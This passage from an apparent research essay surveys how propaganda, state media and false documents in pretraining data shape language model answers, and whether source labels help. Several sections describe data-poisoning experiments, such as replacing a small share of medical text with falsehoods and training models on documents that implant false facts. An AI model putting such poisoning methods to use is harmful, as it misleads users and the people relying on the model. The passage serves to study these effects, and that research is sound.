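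Bergmanis and colleagues excluded the Pravda network from pretraining when they removed sites restricted under EU law. They still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 topics and dropped those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents. Their reason was that Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison. Russian websites may therefore agree about the war without copying one another, and their agreement still wouldn't be independent corroboration. The team did not measure whether the exclusions changed the model's answers.

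A propagandist can publish text in bulk from a single website, without a network of them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank, funded by Israel, whose website published about a hundred reports and more than half a million words in nine days. Ordinary pretraining would treat these reports as about a hundred separate documents, but a developer who grouped text by publisher would see one source with no track record.

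### Trusting those who agree

Any method that measures accuracy by agreement can become circular. It rates sources as accurate because they state accepted facts, then accepts facts because highly rated sources state them. The Google team judged most facts against Freebase, a public database, counting a fact as true if Freebase contained it and false if Freebase gave a different value for the same attribute. Using Freebase to set the sources' starting accuracies roughly halved the algorithm's error, from 0.105 to 0.054. But the team also measured that error partly against Freebase, so the improvement shows closer agreement with Freebase rather than with the world.

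Judging sources by their claims and claims by their sources is circular, and copying makes the problem worse. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava warn that if an algorithm ignores copying in its first round, a widely copied source can win every vote. The algorithm then treats that source's errors as true, so the copiers seem to share only true statements with it, as accurate independent sources would, and the algorithm may never detect the copying.

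Correct dissenters are the most likely to suffer. In 1984 the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium was an important cause of stomach ulcers, which most doctors then attributed to stress and acid. They were right, and later won a Nobel Prize. Suppose an algorithm had rated their paper at 0.95 for accuracy and ten textbooks that disagreed at 0.8 each. On the yes-or-no question of whether the bacterium causes ulcers, the paper's vote is ln 19, or 2.94. Ten independent textbooks would outvote it with a combined 13.86. But if all ten had relied on the same earlier research, they would count as one source with a vote of 1.39, and the paper's answer would have an 83% chance of being right.

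An algorithm that missed the shared origins would also underrate the paper. If five of the paper's 20 claims were about the bacterium and the algorithm classified them as false, its estimate of the paper's accuracy would fall from 0.95 to about 0.71, and it would give the paper's other claims less weight. Detecting shared origins is therefore as important for protecting dissenters as for catching propagandists.

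Most dissenters are wrong, so a developer can't simply reward disagreement. Everyone also has to start by trusting some sources. Schlichtkrull admits that a background check relies on sources that need checking themselves, so it can establish trust only for someone who already trusts some of them. Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers also began with newspapers they knew to be reputable.

Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's agreement, such as the names on the covers of the 100 books, can break the circle. Later events can do the same for old disputes. A developer could collect questions that were open when people wrote about them and that experiments or records have since settled, then score each source on what it stated at the time. This test would raise the score of Marshall and Warren and lower that of the textbooks. It would need reliable dates for every document, and it could not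 help with unresolved disputes. For those, a developer could use the estimated accuracies to decide how often each side appears in the training data, while keeping the side that is losing the vote.

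## What unreliable documents do to a model's answers

Choosing text by its sources makes sense only if a model's answers reflect the claims in its training documents. Experiments broadly support this premise, though the answers don't always match the claim that most documents make. How much a falsehood affects the answers depends on its share of the training text on that subject, and on whether the model can distinguish reliable authors from unreliable ones.

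### TruthfulQA and larger models

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to test models for imitative falsehoods. They wrote questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, and tried them on the largest version of GPT-3. They dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and used that experience to write 380 more without testing them. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250.

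One question illustrates the lower scores of larger models. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues had picked many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, so some of the failures might have come from odd wording rather than a learned misconception. But larger models also did worse in another family of models, which they had not used to pick questions. And when they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

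This decline later reversed in even larger models. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a score of about 85 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, though that model could revise its answers using retrieved documents. Newer models may also have been trained on the questions, which have been public since 2021. TruthfulQA therefore can't isolate the effect of pretraining text, because that requires changing only the text.

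### A small share of false medicine

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how false medical text in training data affects a model in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, which AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises. According to the technology site TechSpot, they chose 60 medical topics, which together account for about 4.5% of the documents in an open corpus called the Pile. In altered copies of the corpus, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one medical field with AI-written falsehoods. Models trained on these copies were more likely to give false information about the targeted topics and also produced more harmful content on other medical subjects.

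When the researchers reduced the false text to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. TechSpot gives no rate for a model trained on the original corpus, so we can't tell how many errors the false text added. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, reports a significantly greater risk of medical harm at that share.

False text that makes up 0.001% of the corpus can also be a much larger share of the text on a single topic. If the 60 topics were equally common, each would take up about 0.075% of the Pile. If all the false text were on one topic, it would then be roughly 1.3% of the text on that topic.

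The altered models scored about as well as the others on five standard medical tests. A developer who chooses text by its effect on test results, as the Olmo 3 team did for its mix, could therefore miss this kind of damage. Better prompts and further training on instructions didn't repair the damage.

### State media in the training text

Unlike Alber and colleagues, who created their falsehoods for the experiment, Waight, Yang and colleagues studied text that a government had already circulated (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, 2026). They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open web corpus, for five-word phrases from media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24%.

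Some of these documents come from outside official outlets. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. A filter that dropped only state media sites would miss many of these copies.

Waight and colleagues gave copies of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, additional pretraining, each on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted state media, other state-controlled media, or ordinary web pages from CulturaX. They asked each copy about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of Llama 2 without this additional pretraining. After training on only 6,400 scripted media documents, the model gave the more pro-government answer to prompts in Chinese in nearly 80% of comparisons,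 where 50% would mean no difference.

According to the companion page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, all three sets made answers more favourable, but scripted media did so most. Part of the shift comes from training on Chinese web text of any kind, which contains state media, so the gap between the sets is a better measure of what scripting adds than the total shift. The experiment shows that a model picks up the slant of its documents, but not how much less truthful it becomes, because a favourable answer can be true.

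Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing the purpose or which language each answer came from. They rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models also favoured governments more in the local language where the press was less free. These comparisons are only correlational, since people who write in different languages may hold different views for other reasons. Solomon Messing, another of the researchers, repeated the work on current models and reported on his blog, solomonmg, that the main findings still hold. The correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89 across 38 countries.

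### False posts about the Australian bushfires

A more recent experiment compares training on false documents with training on corrected versions of them. In January 2020, Facebook posts stated that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over fires of all kinds and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued the training of a Qwen3.5 model on a small corpus in which 100 passages, 1.76% of the tokens, were either misleading posts, corrected posts or neutral text. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

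The model trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that didn't mention arson. The count ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 answers across three training runs, but neither comparison model exceeded 1 in any run. Some answers mentioned the arrests without the false figure of 183, so a test that looked only for that number would have missed them.

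Tian and Rizoiu also found that a model can state a falsehood without acting on it consistently. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In a guessing game based on their yes-or-no answers about groups of cities, the result was the false capital only 3% to 21% of the time, though this was still 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements. A single direct question is therefore a poor measure of how a false document has affected a model.

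### When false documents disagree with one another

All these falsehoods told a consistent story. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether consistency matters by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov measured the model's preference as

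share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error-making program could have written. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%.

With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the truth. With the consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long, which is close to no preference. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. Replacing names consistently in Wikipedia text, so that every "France" became "Japan", also left models with no preference for the true version. The one exception was a false rule that changed only one step of a calculation, where models slightly preferred the correct answer.

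When the false rule was more common than the truth, the model usually preferred it. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

Disagreement among false documents helps the truth in another way. Suppose 40% of the documents on a question give the right answer, and the other 60% are divided equally among six wrong ones. Each wrong answer has only 10%, so a model that copies these frequencies and gives its most probable answer will be right, but it would be wrong if the 60% all shared one misconception. As in the calculation for weighing sources, common myths and coordinated propaganda are the hardest cases because the documents supporting them agree.

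Krestnikov's models are far smaller than commercial ones, and mathematics has clearer rules than politics or medicine. But the experiment shows that training a model only to predict text does not generally favor true statements over false ones.

### Learning who is speaking

So far the explanation has been mainly about frequency. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models also learn to recognise kinds of speaker. Reliable authors may have features in common, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and a model can use these to group them into what the researchers call a truthful persona. It then infers from a prompt which kind of speaker is likely to be writing and answers accordingly. In simplified form, with k standing for each kind of speaker,

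P(answer | question) = Σ P(k | question) × P(answer | k, question)

In the earlier knuckle-cracking example, the correct answer had a probability of 30% when nothing distinguished the textbooks from other sources. If the question's wording makes it 90% likely that the text comes from a textbook, the correct answer's probability rises to 90%, even though the corpus hasn't changed.

Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an instruction-following model. They first trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to predict whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully. The probe used only the activity up to the end of the question, before Alpaca began to answer. Its F1 score was about 65%, better than guessing, so the question already contained some information about whether the answer would be true.

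They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on other questions from the set, which were about unrelated facts. Human judges rated the answers.

| Further training | Truthful answers on unseen TruthfulQA questions | Truthful answers on a separate test of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
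| Ordinary trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| Another general question set (MS MARCO) | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model about the climate, so the gain on TruthfulQA suggests a general shift towards truthful answers. But part of the gain may come from the model learning to say "no", which Joshi and colleagues note is often right because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On the separate test, the gain from true answers was small enough to be chance, although the harm from false ones was clear.

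To study the role of pretraining text, the researchers created artificial corpora of arithmetic equations. Each equation began with the name of an agent, and each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one corpus, some agents used the true meanings at least 80% of the time and others at most 20%. In another, every agent was reliable on some operators and unreliable on the rest. The researchers then asked small models to complete equations in which an agent used an operator that the models had never seen that agent use.

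When the corpus contained a consistently truthful group, the model assigned an operator's true meaning to a new truthful agent and its false meaning to a new untruthful one. Without such a group, this pattern disappeared, and the model assigned the false meaning even to the most truthful agent. The corpus still included the true meaning of every operator, but nothing in it linked the agents who used those meanings.

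In the model trained with a truthful group, probes could recover both the true and the false answer, whichever agent was speaking. If large models work the same way, later training may only need to change which answer they give, and unreliable documents need not spoil a corpus if the model can tell them from reliable ones.

### When unreliable text sounds reliable

Real text seldom meets that condition as well as the arithmetic corpus, which named the agent at the start of every equation. Ordinary text often omits its source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, argues that models therefore have to distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. These can mislead, since the front group's article on the minimum wage reads more like a reliable source than the economist's hurried reply does.

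Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, gave three chatbots false statements written as tweets, blog posts, news reports or research papers. The more credible the style, the less accurate the chatbots' answers became. The statements were in the prompt, so the effect in pretraining could differ.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models during pretraining by putting obviously true and obviously false claims in the prompt, then testing the models on surprising truths and common misconceptions. A model that had learned only what sounds true would do badly. Performance rose and fell instead of steadily improving, so more pretraining doesn't reliably teach a model to tell what is true from what sounds true.

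If Bloch was right about witnesses, real authors partly resemble the agents who were each right about different operators. A model may then need to learn who is reliable on medicine and who on law, which is harder than learning to recognise one truthful group. These results give developers reason to worry most about unreliable documents that look like reliable ones.

### A falsehood that is rare and outnumbered

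If 1% of the documents on a subject contain a falsehood, a model that repeats claims according to their frequency alone should seldom repeat it. The same is true if the model imitates the kind of speaker the prompt suggests (the persona account), unless that speaker seems unreliable. Whether a particular myth is rare depends on how many pages in Common Crawl support or refute it.

A few documents can still have some effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 40 false facts. With one document per fact, the model's belief rate was 8%. It rose to 28% with 100 documents and 32% with 500. This training came after pretraining, with no other text mixed in, so the same number of documents spread through trillions of tokens would probably have less effect.

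Related facts can also outnumber a falsehood. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 documents about a single false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model often accepted plausible claims and maintained them when directly challenged. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

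Removing rare falsehoods should therefore improve most answers only a little. It may still be worth doing in medicine, because a wrong answer can injure someone and the results of Alber and colleagues suggest that falsehoods can do measurable harm when they make up about 1% of the text on a topic.

### A falsehood that dominates its topic

State media can make up a large part of the text available in a language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that it accounts for 17.8% of Uyghur web data and 7.8% of Belarusian. Its share of political text may be much higher, as it is in Chinese. The evidence suggests that in such languages a model will usually repeat the dominant account, especially if the sources for that account agree with one another.

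Selection by source should help most in this case, but mild measures may not be enough. Suppose 80 of 100 documents on a subject repeat a falsehood and 20 are correct. If the model's answers follow frequency, training on the false documents a quarter as often makes the false and correct answers equally likely. To reduce the falsehood's share of answers to 20%, a developer would have to train on the false documents one sixteenth as often.

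On the persona account, a correct minority can also prevail if the model recognises it as more reliable, though repetition may prevent this too. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information in their prompts. The models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less favoured source's claim could reverse the preference. If pretraining works similarly, a model will sometimes adopt the more frequent claim even when it can identify the better source.

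### A subject with no good source

Sometimes the corpus contains no correct account. Waight, Yang and colleagues point out in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that when a country bans criticism of its government, that criticism is also missing from the training text. Removing the state's version cannot restore it. Joshi and colleagues likewise expect a truthful persona not to help where a model has seen no true statements. In such cases, filtering can at best produce a model that admits it doesn't know.

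Slocum and colleagues offer some evidence that leaving out false documents helps preserve a model's honest admissions of ignorance. They asked Llama about events that happened after its original training data ended. It declined to answer about half the time, saying that the event was too recent. After they trained it on false documents about those events, it declined only 20% of the time.

A model can use a recent date as a sign that it may lack information, but most gaps have no such sign. If the only report that a village was captured comes from the army claiming the capture, a developer can drop the report, but the model may still guess whether the village was captured from what happened to others nearby.

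## Labelling sources instead of removing them

If the only report of a village's capture comes from the army that claims to have captured it, a developer can keep the report and put the army's name at the top. Historians do much the same when they write that the army reported the capture. Labels help only if the model learns to treat statements differently depending on who made them. Most experiments with labels have measured whether they make training faster, and fewer have tested whether models learn to rely on some sources more than others.

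### Training with a web address at the top

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, call their method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". It has four steps:

1. Take the domain name from each document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org.
2. Put the domain name on a line of its own above the document.
3. Train the model to predict the document but not the label.
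4. For the last 10% of training, use documents without labels.

If c is the label, training in the third step reduces the sum

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This is the ordinary pretraining sum, except that the model can use the label in every prediction. Gao and colleagues also tried training on the label, which made test results slightly worse. The last step, the cooldown, is there because users don't begin their questions with a web address. When tested without labels, a model that had seen them throughout training averaged 50.3% across ten tests, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model.

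With the cooldown, the labelled 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model of the same size needed 240 billion tokens to reach that score, so labels reduced the data needed by a third. Adding them takes almost no extra work, because a crawl already records each page's address.

TruthfulQA was one of the ten tests, and its results are much less consistent than the averages.

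| Model and corpus | Average, no labels | Average, labels | TruthfulQA, no labels | TruthfulQA, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, DCLM | 51.5 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 55.7 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 59.2 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 57.8 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 53.2 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 38.9 |

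Labels improved the average score every time, but they improved truthfulness only in the models with 1.6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues trained each model once, so some of these differences may be chance. A higher TruthfulQA score can also mean that a model has learned less. As Lin and colleagues argued, a model that has learned its text poorly will repeat fewer of the misconceptions in it. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 39.1 after a tenth of its training and 35.2 at the end. The model without a cooldown scored 41.0, although it did worse than the ordinary model on all nine other tests.

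### Why labels speed up learning

One explanation for the faster learning is that the model learns which websites are most useful. To see whether the names mattered, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, and the average score stayed at 56.7%. The labels therefore worked without identifying a site as Wikipedia, for example, as long as pages from the same site shared a label. Short topic descriptions written by another language model worked almost as well, at 56.6%.

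Labelling documents by website restores some of the grouping by creator that a pipeline loses when it mixes one creator's documents with millions of others. The grouping is still cruder than an archivist's, because one creator can run several websites.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) later found, in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, that the benefit depends on the kind of label. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, leaving 10% of the text unlabelled and spreading it throughout training instead of saving it for the end. With full web addresses as labels, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. But this advantage was seen when the prompt included five worked examples (47.8% against 46.7%) and almost vanished without them (46.9% against 46.7%). They also could not reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because they used different text, models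 and testing software.

Labelling pages with their FineWeb-Edu quality scores didn't help, and adding the score to a label that gave the page's URL cancelled the URL's benefit. *Beyond URLs* reports that the scores were too coarse. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that score 3, 4 or 5, so the label had just three possible values. Two-digit scores did speed up training.

| Label before each document | Average on nine tests |
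|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Domain name only | 47.2 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, described freely | 47.3 |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

The last row is the most surprising, because those tokens carried no information about the document. The researchers found that the model's use of the tokens varied with the quality of the text that followed, so the model was apparently inferring the quality itself. Full addresses may also help for a reason unrelated to trust, because the end of an address often summarises the page and the model can copy words from it.

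Faster learning is therefore not evidence of better judgement about sources. Random strings speed up training as much as real domain names do, and even identical tokens help a little. The nine tests cover school science, common sense and reading, but none measures truthfulness. The quality scores measure educational value, so their success doesn't show that a label for reliability would work.

### Useful text and true text

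Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a much larger benefit from labels under artificial conditions. They trained models on invented biographies containing facts such as a person's birthday, university and employer, and calculated how many bits of this information each model stored. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, with no other text, a model stored about one bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, it stored about a twentieth as much. Putting the same special token at the start of every biography raised this to half the junk-free amount.

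For a model of 100 million parameters, that means storing roughly 100 million bits without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the special token. The training data didn't explain that the token marked useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding the token to putting wikipedia.org before every Wikipedia paragraph. Repetition also helps. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, junk reduced storage only 1.3-fold, even without the token. Labels should therefore matter most for facts that the corpus rarely repeats.

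This result is about remembering claims, whether or not they are true. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, point out that text counted as useful here because its subjects came up often, rather than because it agreed with other evidence. A website that repeated the same medical myths on hundreds of pages would meet that standard, and its label could help a model remember them.

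### Answering without a label

Even a model that has learned exactly what each source asserts needs some way to choose between them when a user asks a question. In the knuckle-cracking example, where 30 of 100 documents are textbooks with the correct answer, labels could teach a model to give that answer 100% of the time after a textbook's label and never after the others. But if the question has no label and gives no hint of who should answer it, the probability of the correct answer is

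0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30

which is the same as without labels. A cooldown on the ordinary mixture of text would teach the model this default. A developer could instead use only trusted sources in the cooldown, so that the model learns to answer unlabelled questions as those sources would. Gao and colleagues didn't try this.

The researchers did try adding a web address to the question as a label. On a test of common sense, their model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. The model may have learned that trivia sites are accurate, or only that they contain quiz answers. On TruthfulQA, the invented address www.factcheckfun.com raised the labelled model's score by 1.6 points and the ordinary model's by 1.9, so the gain evidently didn't depend on training with labels.

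A developer can also exaggerate a label's influence. Fan and colleagues calculate each possible next token's score with and without the label, then use

adjusted score = s₀ + γ(s_c − s₀)

where s₀ is the score without the label, s_c is the score with it, and γ sets the strength. A γ of 1 gives the ordinary labelled answer, and they mostly used 1.5. Topic and format labels proved effective for steering text this way even though they hadn't made training faster. With a label for reliable sources, however, the formula would exaggerate whatever distinguishes those sources from the rest, and that might be their formal style. Fan and colleagues also warn that the adjusted probabilities no longer represent the model's own uncertainty, which is a drawback if users want to know how sure it is.

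Labels can even make a model worse at identifying the kind of text it is given. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial languages. Each language had five levels of grammar rules with two options at each level, making 32 possible grammars. Half of the training strings had labels showing which options they followed. The researchers gave the model the start of an unlabelled string and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically.

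Given five tokens, a model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, while one trained with full labels never did. With ten tokens the rates were 83% and 74%, and with 25 they were about equal. A model trained with labels for three of the five levels succeeded only 7% of the time with five tokens, but 88% with ten, which was better than the unlabelled model. The labelled models had apparently relied on the labels and learned less about recognising a grammar from a few tokens.

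Users often ask short questions, which contain few clues about the author. If a model answers truthfully partly because it infers that a reliable kind of author is speaking, as the persona experiments suggest, labels could weaken that inference on short questions. Higuchi and colleagues didn't use a cooldown, and real questions contain more clues than five tokens of an invented language. But their result fits Fan and colleagues' finding that labels helped only with longer prompts.

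### Learning which tag to believe

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. They used Pythia, an open pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced the people's names with random strings, or aliases, and trained the model further in two stages.

1. In the first stage, the model read definitions linking aliases to people, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random six-letter tags. After the reliable tag, the definition always fitted the answers, so xyz was a queen. After the unreliable tag it never did. An alias defined as Socrates might have lived in the United Kingdom.
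2. In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions or answers about them.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The tags were the model's only clue to which of the new definitions were reliable, and it answered more questions in line with the definitions that followed the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with different tags and aliases, and it was larger when they asked directly for an alias's real name. They found the same effect in other models, including Llama 2. In Pythia models, it first became noticeable at a billion parameters.

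In another version, each tag correctly indicated whether a definition was accurate only 95% of the time. The model then absorbed the reliable tag's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable tag's occasional true ones, even though the training questions showed which definitions were true. Langlois and Seignobos warned historians against this mistake of judging the author instead of the statement. When the tags were right only half the time, the model ignored them.

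In the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues introduced a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one, which is hard to explain if it had simply learned to trust the reliable tag. The first stage may have made it learn less from definitions with either familiar tag, and least from those with the unreliable one, but the researchers say they are unsure. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

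The researchers suggest two possible mechanisms. The first concerns how training adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each batch of text. An adjustment for a definition may also improve answers about the same person, and measurements taken after the first stage had begun showed that the adjustments for definitions and answers pointed in more similar directions for the reliable tag. The second is that the model may store the two tags' definitions in different places and learn to use only one of them. The effect weakened as the researchers increased the number of examples in each batch, but the model's general performance also declined, so this result doesn't settle which explanation is correct.

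The model also seems not to have retained which source gave it each definition. The researchers trained a linear probe on its internal activity as it read a question about an alias, and the probe could not identify which tag had come with the definition. A model like this might treat the army's figure of 900 enemy dead as doubtful but be unable to attribute it to the army. The probe succeeded when the tag was between the alias and the name instead of before both. A source's name inside the sentence may therefore be easier to retain than a label at the top of the document, though random tags are very different from ordinary prose.

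### Two news sources that disagree

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented 60 chatbots and two publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot's task differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions that agreed with one publication or the other. The researchers trained the largest GPT-3 on all of this text and asked it to state the tasks of the remaining 20.

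The model gave TechNews's account of the other chatbots 98% of the time when the unsourced descriptions always agreed with TechNews, 100% when they agreed 90% of the time, and 92% when they agreed 75% of the time. When the two publications were equally reliable, it gave TechNews's account 60% of the time. Both publications described every test chatbot, so the model couldn't have chosen by counting how often each account appeared. At 75% agreement, it also favoured TechNews more strongly than TechNews's record alone would suggest.

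The model only had to state each task. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether it would perform the task that the more reliable publication described, and the early results were inconclusive. In both this experiment and the one by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent. A model might therefore treat a website that repeated popular medical myths as reliable.

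Each source was also equally reliable on every subject, so neither experiment shows whether a model can learn to trust a source on one subject but not on another.

### Documents marked as false

Models may be able to learn to discount a source from its track record, but recent experiments suggest that explicit warnings about a source often work no better.

Slocum and colleagues put the same label at the start of every document they used to teach Llama 3.3 a false claim, and left the ordinary web pages mixed in with them unlabelled, to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. The model still stated the claim when asked about the subject without the label, though nothing in the training had indicated that the label meant "unreliable". Telling the model afterwards that it had just been trained on something false, and should answer from common sense and first principles,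 lowered its belief only slightly. Letting another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer before it answered made no consistent difference.

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on documents that flag a claim as false makes the model believe the claim. According to a news report on the work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents repeated the warning many times, presented the claim as fiction, or attributed it to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website.

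One false claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres gold medal in 2024. The researchers asked the trained models who would win a race between Sheeran and someone who runs the distance in 12 seconds, and they still answered that Sheeran would win easily. Adding specific corrections, such as that Noah Lyles had won the gold, reduced belief to an average of 39.9% across six such claims.

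In a smaller test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on definitions that used "is" and "is not" instead of random tags. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked directly for a person's name, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country. It had partly learned the negation, but not well enough to use it in indirect questions.

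### Reconciling the experiments

Part of the conflict arises because the experiments measured different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured a difference in how much their model learned from two sources, and it still learned from the less reliable one. In the first stage, definitions tagged as unreliable made its answers slightly less accurate than no definitions at all. A label can therefore make a model believe a source less without making it disbelieve the source.

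The training formula suggests why a warning can fail. Training on a document that contains a warning followed by a claim increases P(claim | warning). The model can achieve this by making the claim more probable only after such warnings, or by making it more probable everywhere. Both reduce the sum equally, so the document alone doesn't make the first outcome more likely. Other training text can, by giving the correct answer where there is no warning. The question-and-answer pairs did this for Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first set of aliases, and the unsourced descriptions did it for 40 of Berglund and colleagues' chatbots. The correction about Noah Lyles also supplied a rival answer, which may be why it reduced belief when general warnings had not.

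When a model answers, source labels may also help it choose between two rival accounts more than they help it doubt the only account it has. Each of Berglund and colleagues' test chatbots had two descriptions, and the model nearly always chose the one from the better source. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' second stage, each new alias had only one definition, and the tags made a small difference. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the experiments used different models and tasks.

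The experiments on belief all used small, narrow collections of text, and most of them trained models after pretraining. Pretraining may teach the distinction better because it covers the same subjects from many sides. For example, fanfiction.net supplies 0.148% of the documents in DCLM, about twice as many as the *New York Times*, yet models seldom present fan fiction plots as real events. Other pages describe the same characters as fictional, and a lone warning doesn't provide that kind of competing evidence.

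A more decisive test would use real source labels from the start of pretraining. Researchers could invent plausible claims and insert some only under the labels of websites with good records and others only under the labels of websites with poor records, keeping the wording and number of copies the same. They would then ask the model about the claims without any label, and compare its answers with those of a model trained without these documents. They would also ask who made each claim. If the first model affirmed the poorly sourced claims no more often than the second, and still attributed them correctly, labelling would be better than removal.

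Until someone runs that test, developers have more reason to rely on labels when the corpus contains a competing account than when a doubtful source is the only one. A label on the front group's article about the minimum wage might help a model choose between it and the many competing accounts. But a model may well learn from the army's report that the village was captured, even if the report is labelled, because the corpus contains no other account.

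## What selection costs in capability and coverage

A developer who can't rely on a label to make a model doubt a document can only drop the document or train on it less often. Either way, the model also learns less from the document's true statements, vocabulary and reasoning. This matters little if better text can replace the document, but a great deal if nothing else covers the subject.

### How web text overtook curated collections

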